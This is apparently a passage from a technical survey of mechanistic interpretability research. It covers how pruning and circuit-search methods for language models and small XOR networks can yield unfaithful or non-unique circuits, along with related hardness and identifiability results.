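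The circuits also looked easy to understand. In the punctuation circuit, an attention head copies a positive signal from question words such as "do" and a negative signal from pronouns such as "you". It attends more to earlier tokens. If it gives the first word a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, "do you" produces 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and "you do" produces −0.2, so the sign shows whether the sentence is a question.

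Gao and colleagues had replaced the activation of each removed node with its average. Drori changed this important setting and used zero instead, because zeros gave smaller circuits in almost every comparison. The circuit for the pronoun task had about 10 nodes with zeros and about 100 with averages.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

In one test, Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right answer made no sense. After a female name, the sentence had to end in "when", as in "when rita went to the woods, when". After a male name, it had to end in "is". The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it and gave the required word an average probability above 95%. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar score.

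The search probably succeeded because the model has parts that distinguish male from female names and parts that affect the scores of "is" and "when", and because there are so many ways to combine them. There are about 4 × 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from a model with 10,000. Drori was somewhat reassured that the nonsense circuit was larger than the real one, but still worried that so few nodes were enough.

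### Parts that change when the rest is gone

Another test compared activations before and after pruning. In the original model, one attention head attends from the last token back to the name, as expected in a model that has to pick a pronoun. In the pruned pronoun circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the only values it keeps are large on names and close to zero elsewhere. In an eight-token text, a value of 8 on the name and 0 on the other tokens averages to 1, so the name's signal gets through even though the head no longer locates the name. Someone who studied only the circuit would miss the step in which the original model finds the name.

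Individual nodes changed too. Drori gives three examples:

- One node in a two-name circuit is negative on female names after pruning. In the original model, it is positive on male names.
- Another node in a two-name circuit shows the gender of the first name at the last token, and lowers the score of "him" if the name is female. In the original model, its activation at the last token doesn't depend on the first name.
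- A node in a punctuation circuit detects questions after pruning but not in the original model.

The first example is the least worrying, because the node is higher for male names than for female ones in both cases and may pass on much the same information. The other two are strong evidence of unfaithfulness, because those nodes cannot have done the same job in the original model as they do in the circuit.

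### Right answers by the wrong rule

The last test used the two-name task. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. Two different rules get all of these right. A "good" circuit outputs the pronoun for the first name's gender. A "bad" circuit looks at the second name and outputs the pronoun for the opposite gender. Changing one name separates them:

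| Sentence so far | Right answer | Good circuit | Bad circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" | him | him | her |

(Alex counts as a male name in these stories.)

Drori ran the search 100 times on the model with a width of 3,072, changing only the random starting mask and the order of the examples. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15 on the opposite-gender sentences. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when the names had the same gender, as the bad rule would. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender sentences and 0.89 on opposite-gender ones.

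Drori concludes that the original model must have used the good rule. The small drop from 0.89 to 0.81 means the second name may have had some influence, but a model that relied mainly on the bad rule could not have scored 0.81. A researcher who ran the search only once could easily have got a small, readable and wrong account of the model, and its score on the original sentences would not have shown the mistake.

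### How a search can cheat

Pruning can produce a misleading circuit by switching off parts whose effects cancel. Suppose three nodes add 1, 5 and −5 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one, giving the full model a lead of 1. If the search switches off the last two nodes together, the lead is still 1, and the circuit seems to consist of a single node. But both discarded nodes have large effects. If only the node that adds 5 were switched off, the lead would be −4 and the model would get the answer wrong. In a comment on Drori's post, one of the developers of parameter decomposition wrote that in a very large network, a search can get almost any result this way with very few nodes.

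*Layer normalization* can also make one node in a pruned circuit appear to contribute as much as many nodes do in the full model. Transformers regularly rescale the residual stream to a standard size, which can make a weak signal strong. Suppose that in the full model, many nodes together add 10 units in the direction of the right answer, and the stream has a size of 20. Dividing by 20 leaves a signal of 0.5. A circuit with only one of those nodes might add 1 unit, but if pruning has also shrunk the stream to a size of 2, dividing by 2 gives 0.5 again.

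To prevent this, Drori recorded the scaling factors in the full model and used them in the pruned one. In the example, the single node's signal would then be 1/20. Circuits became much larger at the same loss, which is good evidence that the search had been exploiting the rescaling. But the fix did not reliably lead to the good rule. With it, in the two-name task, circuits from the width-3,072 model did better on same-gender sentences, while those from the width-1,024 model did worse. Drori suspects this difference may be partly due to lucky or unlucky search settings.

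### How far the criticism reaches

Drori says these results show a flaw in the pruning method and are little evidence of whether weight-sparse training is promising. A sparse model could have small, faithful circuits that this method fails to find. But Gao and colleagues used the same kind of method to get their main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits, and Drori wants to know whether that result holds with a method designed for faithfulness.

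Using zeros instead of averages also limits what the tests show about the published circuits. Drori now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though much larger ones. Gao and colleagues used averages, and their bracket circuit correctly predicted surprising errors in the full model. A circuit like Drori's bad one would have failed such a test.

Gao and colleagues call their check "by no means maximally faithful". In early experiments, they found it much harder to meet even one condition of a stricter test called *causal scrubbing*, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. They argued that using averages was still acceptable, because pushing activations outside their normal range should hurt performance much more often than it helps. In Drori's result with layer normalization, however,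 shrinking the activations did help.

Nobody has settled on a good measure of faithfulness. Drori tried ranking nodes by how much the loss rose when each was removed, then counting how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored badly. But many of the top nodes that the circuits lacked were active almost everywhere, and Drori suspects that they only keep activations in their normal range, much as a constant would, in which case a circuit could reasonably leave them out.

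### Ablations chosen by an adversary

The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which parts outside the circuit to switch off, instead of switching them all off at once. After the researcher chooses which parts to keep, the adversary looks for the combination of other parts whose removal does the most damage. In the example with three nodes, the adversary would switch off only the one that adds 5, and the single-node circuit would fail. A milder version chooses the combinations at random.

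Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried both versions on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They first split its weight matrices into simple parts, each made by multiplying a column by a row. About 10,000 of these parts were in use, with about 205 needed for a typical token. They then looked for the parts that predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability from the selected parts under different ablations of the rest:

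| How the researchers selected the parts | Parts | Rest switched off | Random ablation | Adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the rest switched off | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | under 0.0005 |
| With random ablation | 14 | not given | not given | under 0.0005 |
| With random and adversarial ablation | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part graph would look convincing without the last column. One of its two pathways carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost". The other detects the verb and makes an object pronoun more likely. The same six parts also work for "The lady lost her crown". They match the strongest pathways in the 150-part graph almost exactly, so the small graph is right about the main pathways. But it leaves out the parts that suppress other predictions, and the adversary can make those predictions more likely than the correct one.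 Even the 150-part graph is incomplete, since the adversary lowers its probability to 0.443. It also doesn't reproduce the model's uncertainty, because its probability is 1.000 when everything else is switched off, far above the full model's 0.586.

A result on brackets is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on an adversary. The task was to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one attention layer's output parts at the last token from the full model, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same parts from the pruned graph, with everything else off, it stayed at about 1.000. The usual test had made these parts look irrelevant, although the full model relied on them. With adversarial ablation, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

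Bushnaq and colleagues also give a reason to require that an explanation hold no matter which unneeded parts are removed. Suppose someone invents a separate part for each training sentence that gives the right answer for that sentence but has nothing to do with how the model works. This list of answers passes the test if all the other parts are removed, but fails if some are left in, because they interfere. The stricter requirement also lets researchers combine explanations, since the parts that explain one sentence and the parts that explain another should together still explain both.

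The adversary can be too strong, however. When it had 20 steps to find harmful ablations across the whole model, the model's predictions diverged moderately from the original's, by 0.83, where 0 is a perfect match. With 320 steps, the divergence was 40. Some of that divergence reflects real gaps in the explanation, but an adversary with enough steps can also break a correct circuit by adding up random noise from unused parts. Making it choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of texts partly prevents this, because it can't then exploit the noise in a particular sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know exactly how strong the adversary should be, but they suggest requiring an explanation to survive the ablations that people might realistically want to perform.

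In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from their full models. The name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small and a circuit for completing Python function documentation both behaved differently from their full models even on ordinary examples of their tasks. Wang and colleagues' name-choosing circuit recovered 87% of the gap between the names on average, and an average can hide such cases.

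### Simplified models on new inputs

Researchers knew before these tests that a simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs but differ from it on unfamiliar ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The first layer computes each bracket's depth, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

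They then simplified the second layer's queries and keys by projecting them onto their most important directions. With only four of the 32 dimensions kept, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so someone who relied on the simplification would have underestimated the original.

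Another simplification had the opposite effect. It put all of the model's attention on the bracket with the highest score instead of spreading it over several. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns, but did slightly better at depths greater than those in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplification can therefore remove a weakness that a researcher would want to know about.

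*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows one way this can happen. A network had learned an easy feature and a hard one, and the easy one accounted for more of the variation in its activations. Keeping only the two directions with the most variation preserved the easy feature perfectly but left the hard one at chance. The hard feature needed at least four directions. A simplification that keeps the largest signals may therefore drop the part of the computation that is hardest to explain.

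Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were larger for predictions that require a precise rule, such as matching brackets, than for predictions supported by many local clues. Searches for minimal circuits mostly use tasks with precise rules, so they may be especially prone to this problem.

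### Removing connections from dense models

In dense models, researchers often remove the connections between components instead of whole nodes. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, use gradients to optimize which connections to keep, much as Gao and colleagues do for nodes. They argue that earlier automatic methods were slow or relied on inaccurate approximations. Choosing connections by training makes larger models practical to search, but it also gives the search more freedom to find a combination that works without being what the model used.

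In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) searched for circuits in eight dense models with up to 4 billion parameters by ranking their connections and removing the least important. The largest network has 43,993 possible connections between its attention heads and neuron layers. Each removed connection carries the activation from a similar sentence with a different answer, which keeps activations closer to normal than setting them to zero would. The resulting circuits often had hundreds of connections. A circuit with 400 connections has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets, so nobody can check them all to see whether a smaller circuit would work.

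### Retraining a model to shrink its circuits

A dense model may spread a task over many parts simply because nothing in its training favoured fewer. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continue training an existing model until its attention is sparse. In every head, each token has an on-off gate for every token it could attend to, and training minimizes

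number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ

where τ is slightly above the original model's loss. A multiplier sets how heavily training penalizes the loss. When the loss is below τ, the multiplier falls and the pressure to close gates grows. When the loss is too high, the multiplier rises until the model recovers.

GPT-2 small ended up with 0.22% of its attention links open, and its loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B ended up with 0.44% open, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter when copying a string took 61 attention heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse version. Across all the tasks, circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than those in the originals.

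Retraining GPT-2 to be sparse reorganized its computation as well as removing unimportant links. Draye and colleagues compared the heads that mattered most for choosing names and for completing a range of years, and found that 40% to 50% were the same before and after retraining. Individual attention links overlapped by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads.

Draye and colleagues write that such differences are "not a failure mode". They wanted a model with the same abilities and a simpler way of producing them, and never meant to preserve the dense model's circuit, which they consider too spread out to understand. In a small experiment on adding two-digit numbers, an ordinary four-layer network spread information about each digit over the whole text. A sparse one got the same answers more simply, by first using the digits in the right column and then accounting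 for a carry only when there was one.

This result shows that a transformer can add by a simple, readable method, and that training can find that method. It doesn't show that the dense model used the same method. That hardly matters to someone who goes on to use the sparse model, because the explanation is about the model in use. But if someone wants to know why the dense model made a particular mistake, the sparse circuit only suggests where to look.

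### Circuit Condensation

Senthil Kumar's method, published in August 2026, shrinks the circuit for one chosen task. It repeats these steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections by their estimated effect on the task.
2. Remove the weakest 30%.
3. Train a small set of added weights so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's output probabilities.
4. Keep the change if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and general text prediction has worsened by no more than 5%. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

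Step 3 trains the added weights to match the original model's output, not the correct answer. If they were trained on correct answers, they might learn the task from scratch through whichever connections were left. Matching the model's output makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Senthil Kumar tested each of the eight models on four tasks. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the procedure, which changes the model's weights, produced a smaller circuit than the best search of the unchanged model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without the weight changes, the same procedure produced larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction came from changing the model rather than from a better search.

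In 19 runs, the circuit had at most 13 connections, few enough for Senthil Kumar to test every subset (at most 2¹³, or 8,192). Eleven of the 19 circuits were exactly minimal, meaning that no smaller subset kept the required accuracy. Comparable circuits in the unchanged models had at least 68 connections and typically 416. This is a rare case in which "smallest" has an exact answer, though only within one circuit, for one adapted model and one threshold. Counting connections also leaves out the computation inside each head and neuron layer, and the weights added by the method.

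The condensed circuit for choosing names in GPT-2 small contains 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues described. A search of the unchanged model found 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. The condensed circuit therefore includes fewer heads from outside their list but misses more of the heads on it. It keeps all three main name movers and drops some of the backups.

Several checks suggest that the condensed circuits still resemble the original models. In the median run, the condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test examples. In 10 of the 11 cases where Senthil Kumar could compare them, condensed circuits also predicted the original's errors better than circuits of equal size from the unchanged model. In the median run, every connection in the condensed circuit was also in the larger circuit from the unchanged model. These are good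 signs that condensing a model usually strengthens routes it already had.

But one of the checks also shows how the condensed model differs from the original. The S-inhibition heads produce a signal that marks the name to avoid. When Senthil Kumar swapped this signal between sentences, the answer flipped as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit but in only 64.5% in unmodified GPT-2. The original model presumably has other ways to reach the answer, and condensing made it depend more on this one, so the condensed circuit is a better example of the published mechanism than the original model is.

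Senthil Kumar accepts this and says that the circuit describes the adapted model and follows the original closely but not necessarily exactly. The procedure also reduced general ability. On text not used in the procedure, the median model's *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by 9%.

### When two models seem to share a circuit

A claim that two models share a circuit can also depend on how the researcher lists each circuit's parts. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied this in transformers with about 416 million parameters that choose the next step in short logical proofs. For example, a model given proofs of p and of q must combine them to prove "p and q". The proof rules stay fixed while the names and irrelevant facts vary, so differences between circuits cannot come from a change in the task.

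They compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.666, about the value for two lists of ten that share eight heads. This looks like good evidence that the models share a circuit.

Most of that overlap came from how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and in both models the program took whichever came first in its numbering. Suppose the same 100 heads tie for ten places in both models. A program that always takes the first ten will choose the same ten each time, giving an overlap of 1. If it chooses at random, the two lists will share about one head, and the overlap will be about 0.05. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, without changing the circuits or scores, the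 overlap in their comparison fell from 0.666 to 0.028.

Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected from a random choice that took the scores into account. In a separate analysis of individual weights, which had no ties at the cutoff, the overlap between heads was also almost no higher than chance. Even a high overlap can be close to chance. Two circuits extracted from the same model overlapped by about 0.8, but random selections of the same size overlapped by about 0.76.

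The choice of circuit also matters. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds from each model: a compact one that keeps the predictions right, a broader one that includes the parts that read, write and route information, and one that allows a fixed amount of extra loss. Their sizes are not directly comparable because they contain different types of parts. For circuits of the third kind, the ranking of three training conditions by circuit size changed when the allowed extra loss rose from 0.04 to 0.08, so a researcher's conclusion could depend on which threshold they reported.

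The ranking by size was more stable. At a given threshold, it stayed the same whether the researchers treated an attention head's query and key as one part or two. In the sparse model, the compact circuits for proofs that combine two rules had parts missing from the circuits for each rule alone. Removing these extra parts lowered accuracy on combined proofs to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. A circuit can therefore help predict the effect of an ablation in one model even when its list of parts is a poor basis for comparing models.

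Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state which kind of circuit they extracted, how much loss they allowed, how they broke ties, and how much overlap they would expect by chance. They also describe a proof on which both models followed the same general procedure. Attention selected an earlier part of the text and copied information from it, and later neurons raised the score of the right proof step. The two models used different heads and neurons to do this. This is only one example, but it fits the earlier evidence that models of different sizes can carry out the same steps of a computation with different components.

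## XOR networks: how many equally small explanations there are

Drori found that repeated pruning of the same model can produce circuits that follow different rules. An exhaustive search would find the smallest circuit, but there may be several of that size. Even networks that compute *exclusive or* (XOR), which are small enough to check by hand, can have more than one smallest circuit.

XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A hallway light with a switch at each end works this way, since flipping either switch changes the light.

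### Two designs of the same size

A single threshold neuron cannot compute XOR, for the same reason it could not control the four-switch lamp. When C and D are off, that lamp lights exactly when A and B match, which is the opposite of XOR.

Two hidden neurons are enough to compute XOR, and they can do it in two ways. In the first design, one neuron detects that at least one switch is on (OR) and the other detects that both are on (AND). The output neuron subtracts AND from OR. In the second design, one neuron detects that only switch A is on, the other detects that only switch B is on, and the output neuron adds them.

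| A | B | OR | AND | OR − AND | Only A | Only B | Only A + only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both designs have nine parameters, none of them zero, so they are the same size by every measure used so far. Any other design that works is one of these with its two hidden neurons swapped, or with a neuron's output reversed and the next layer adjusted to compensate. A threshold neuron can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two switches. Apart from the pairs used in the two designs, all but one pair of these functions gives the same two outputs for a case where the light should be on and a case where it should be off. The remaining pair copies the switches, so the output neuron would have to compute XOR by itself, which it cannot do.

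### Counting the circuits in one network

A single network can contain both designs. Suppose it has all four hidden neurons, and its output neuron computes OR − AND + only A + only B, with a threshold of 0.5. There are 16 ways to choose which hidden neurons to keep while setting the others to zero. Six of them still compute XOR:

| Neurons kept | Total, both off | Total, only B on | Total, only A on | Total, both on |
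|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A, only B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR, AND, only A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OR, AND, only B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AND, only A, only B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| All four | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Requiring the smallest circuit reduces the six to two, and those two have no hidden neuron in common.

The counts depend on the size of the network and on the task. Adding a fifth neuron that duplicates "only A" raises the number of working circuits from 6 to 14 and the number of smallest ones from two to three. Adding a second output that must show whether both switches are on makes the original network add two binary digits, with XOR giving the digit to write and AND giving the carry. If this output reads only the AND neuron, every circuit must include that neuron. Five circuits remain, and only one of them, OR with AND, has two hidden neurons. An extra task can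 therefore make the smallest circuit unique.

### Several interpretations of one circuit

A single circuit can be interpreted in several ways. In the circuit with OR and AND, the first neuron can be labelled "at least one switch is on", which is true when it outputs 1, or "neither switch is on", which is true when it outputs 0. The second neuron can also be labelled in two ways, which gives four descriptions of the pair. The output neuron has two descriptions as well: AND is never active without OR, so "OR and not AND" and "exactly one of OR and AND" are both correct for all four possible inputs. This gives eight interpretations of a circuit with two hidden neurons.

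The choice of labels is harmless because it changes no predictions. The two accounts of the output neuron, however, predict different results if someone forces OR to 0 and AND to 1. The total would be −1 and the light would stay off, so "OR and not AND" is right. An intervention can therefore distinguish between interpretations that agree on every ordinary input.

Neurons with more than two output values allow more interpretations. Suppose one ReLU neuron outputs A + B, another outputs A + B − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network subtracts twice the second from the first. The first neuron outputs 0, 1 or 2. It looks like OR to someone who treats any positive value as true, and like AND to someone who treats only 2 as true. Someone who reads the value as a number would say the network adds the inputs and subtracts 2 if there is a carry. This is modular addition with p =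 2, and researchers have described both a Clock and a Pizza algorithm for modular addition.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched small networks trained on logic functions and found this kind of ambiguity at every stage. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Looking in the network for candidate algorithms chosen in advance did not help, since more than one algorithm fitted and the same algorithm could fit in more than one place. Sun and Toneva describe the result as a many-to-many relationship between circuits and algorithms.

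### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to let people predict what the network will do and change it in intended ways. If understanding requires a single correct explanation, researchers will need stricter criteria than they now use. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, take the pragmatic view and look for short descriptions that support prediction and control.

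If the pragmatic standard requires predictions about interventions on the full network, it conflicts with the demand for the smallest explanation. In the network with four hidden neurons, removing OR changes nothing because the other two neurons take over, but someone who believes in the circuit with OR and AND will predict that the light can never turn on. Removing AND leaves the light on when both switches are on, while someone who believes in the other circuit will predict no change. Only an account of all four neurons gives the right prediction for every removal.

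### When a function fixes the weights

A theorem that Héctor Sussmann published in 1992 seems to point the other way, because it shows that some networks are the only ones of their size that compute their function. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose neurons apply tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1:

output = s + a₁ tanh(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙ tanh(wₙ·x + bₙ)

Here x is the list of inputs, wᵢ and bᵢ are a neuron's incoming weights and added constant, and aᵢ is its outgoing weight. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, set out the conditions under which such a network is *irreducible*:

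1. Every neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight.
2. No two neurons have the same incoming weights and constant, even after reversing all the signs of one of them.
3. Every neuron has a nonzero outgoing weight.

If two irreducible networks compute the same function, they have the same number of neurons and the same weights, except that the neurons can be in a different order and any neuron can have all its signs reversed, since tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). A network with two hidden neurons can therefore be written in eight equivalent ways. No network of this kind with fewer hidden neurons can compute the same function, so here the smallest network is unique apart from these changes.

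This does not contradict the XOR results, because the theorem requires the networks to agree throughout some region of inputs, and XOR specifies only four points. The two XOR designs can be built from tanh neurons:

first = ½ [tanh(5(A + B) − 2.5) − tanh(5(A + B) − 7.5)]

second = 1 + ½ [tanh(5(A − B) − 2.5) + tanh(5(B − A) − 2.5)]

| A | B | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
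| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The two networks produce the same output for every input in the XOR task but opposite outputs halfway between those inputs. They therefore compute different functions, though both are irreducible. Tasks for language models also consist of separate points, since text is made of tokens and no token lies halfway between "John" and "Mary".

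We also can't use the theorem to find which circuit a larger network uses. A circuit leaves out some of the neurons, but no smaller network can compute exactly the same function as an irreducible one, so by the theorem's standard the only correct circuit is the entire network. Researchers get smaller circuits by accepting a match on selected inputs, often only an approximate one, and then the theorem no longer applies. Bioli and colleagues did prove that if a series of networks matches an irreducible one ever more closely, their weights cannot grow without limit. But the proof requires all the networks to have the same number of hidden neurons, so it doesn't cover comparing a network with its much smaller circuit.

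Deeper networks need further conditions. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* proves uniqueness for deeper tanh networks if all weights and constants are nonzero and certain coincidences among them are absent. Almost any random choice of weights qualifies, but a pruned or weight-sparse network does not, because most of its weights are zero. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) later resolved the question of uniqueness for tanh networks with any feedforward layout. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) notes that the conditions may depend on fine details of the neurons' response. With ReLU neurons, for example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and constant and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so the function does not determine the weights even up to order and sign.

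### How hard it is to find a smallest circuit

Trying every subset is easy with four neurons, but the number of subsets doubles with each additional neuron. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Adolfi and colleagues studied whether any method could be fundamentally faster than trying them all. Their results are for ReLU networks without attention. They define a circuit as a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network when the other neurons are removed.

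Most of the results depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. P contains the problems a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

| Problem | Result | No efficient method exists if |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that works on one input | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
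| Find one that works on every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a harder class | P ≠ NP |
| Get as close as desired to the smallest size | No polynomial-time scheme | P ≠ NP |
| Count the circuits of limited size for one input | #P-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Confine the explosion in running time to the size and depth of the circuit | W[1]-hard | FPT ≠ W[1] |

Finding a 10-neuron circuit by trying every set of 10 neurons takes a number of steps that grows roughly as the tenth power of the network's size. A better method might keep that power the same for circuits of any size, so that the circuit's size would affect only a separate factor multiplying the number of steps. If the conjecture in the last row, FPT ≠ W[1], is true, no such method exists, even for networks with only four layers.

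Nobody has proved either conjecture, so all of these hardness results are conditional.

The proof for a single input turns a known hard problem into a circuit search. Suppose we want to know whether a group of people includes three who all know one another. We build a network with an input neuron, an output neuron, one neuron for each person, and one for each pair who know each other. A pair's neuron is active only if the neurons for both people are, and the output neuron is active only if at least three pair neurons are. A working circuit therefore contains the input and output neurons, at least three pair neurons, and the neurons for everyone in those pairs. Three pairs involve at least three people, so the circuit has at least eight neurons. It has exactly eight only if the three pairs involve just three people, who must then all know one another. The same construction works for groups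 of any size, so a fast way to find the smallest circuit would also be a fast way to find such groups, which is possible only if P = NP.

Circuits that must work on every input are harder still to find, because just checking one is hard. With 30 on-off inputs, a full check covers about a billion cases. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why a circuit can match its model on the tested inputs and then fail on others.

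An easier goal is a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which works on a given input and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. You can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then putting the last one back. If we do this in the XOR network with four hidden neurons, checking all four inputs after each removal, the result depends on the order of removal. Removing "only A" and "only B" first leaves the circuit with OR and AND. Removing AND first changes the answer immediately, so the circuit is the entire network. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automatic method, which removes one component at a time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find the smallest ones.

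These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier to search than the networks in the proofs. Redundancy could help, since a search is more likely to find a working circuit if there are many. But Adolfi and colleagues point out that those circuits may be competing explanations, in which case we learn less from finding any one of them.

### Deciding whether two networks share an interpretation

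Sun and Toneva try to avoid the problem with their test for a shared algorithm, which compares two networks without describing either. Let r be the average number of networks, from 0 to 2, that are closer to their own altered variants than to the other network. The score is

congruity = 1 − |r − 1|

If each network is closer to its own variants half the time, r is 1 and the score is 1, so the test does not distinguish the networks. If each is always closer to its own variants, r is 2 and the score is 0.

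Besides the hand-coded transformers, Sun and Toneva tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on choosing the right name. Similarity scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between models from different families. By this measure, Pythia-160M and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters use the same algorithm. Two pairs of models from different families were more similar than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not establish why.

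The test still depends on finding a circuit first, because it makes the variants by altering parts outside the circuit. In the XOR network with four hidden neurons, a researcher who starts with OR and AND would alter the other two neurons, and one who starts with the other circuit would alter OR and AND, so they would compare different sets of variants. The result also depends on how detailed the interpretation is. An interpretation that leaves out a model's internal workings fits every model with the same outputs, while one that includes every weight fits only one model. Sun and Toneva prove bounds that link similar activations to shared interpretations, but the upper bound becomes loose when an interpretation allows very different implementations.

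### What a limited number of experiments can establish

Even with a precise claim about a circuit, researchers can test only some of the possible inputs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how many interventions are needed to establish such a claim with a chosen risk of error, α. If D is the information that each intervention gives, on average, against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false, then

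expected number of interventions ≥ ln(1/α) / D

Suppose the claim is that a set of attention heads controls the answer more than 90% of the time, and α is 5%. If the true rate is 95%, D is about 0.017 and the minimum number of interventions is about 180. If the true rate is 91%, the minimum is about 5,200. No number of experiments is enough when D is 0, which is the case whenever the experiments only compare the outputs of two networks with identical outputs.

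He, Wu and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of parts that carries the answer. To test a set, they copied its activations from one input into a run on another, and counted a success if the output changed to match the first input's answer. They trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden neurons on *parity*, which extends XOR to longer rows of bits by asking whether the number of 1s is odd. All 30 networks were always right, but their smallest circuits differed in size. With a 90% success threshold, the smallest circuit had two neurons in ten networks, three in 19 and four in one.

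In some language models, however, the smallest circuit was unique. Five models with GPT-2 small's design, trained from different random seeds, each had exactly one pair of heads that passed the 90% threshold for choosing names. The original GPT-2 small needed three heads. These circuits are much smaller than the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues described, because they only have to carry the answer at the last token, not work it out.

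In seven larger models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers registered claims of the form "at most k heads are enough" before testing them. They established 220 of 223 claims, using 32 to about 45,000 interventions per claim. One working set is enough to prove such a claim, but proving that k is the minimum requires ruling out every smaller set. This took about a thousand interventions for all the single heads in a model and 100,000 to 300,000 for all the pairs. In six of 16 combinations of model and task, the researchers proved that the smallest working set they had found was the minimum. Recalling a country's capital required two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

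Checking every pair is feasible, but the work grows rapidly with the size of the sets, so the hardness results still stand. Small samples also increase the risk of accepting false claims. When the researchers simply measured success on 100 prompts, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts they still did so 16% of the time.

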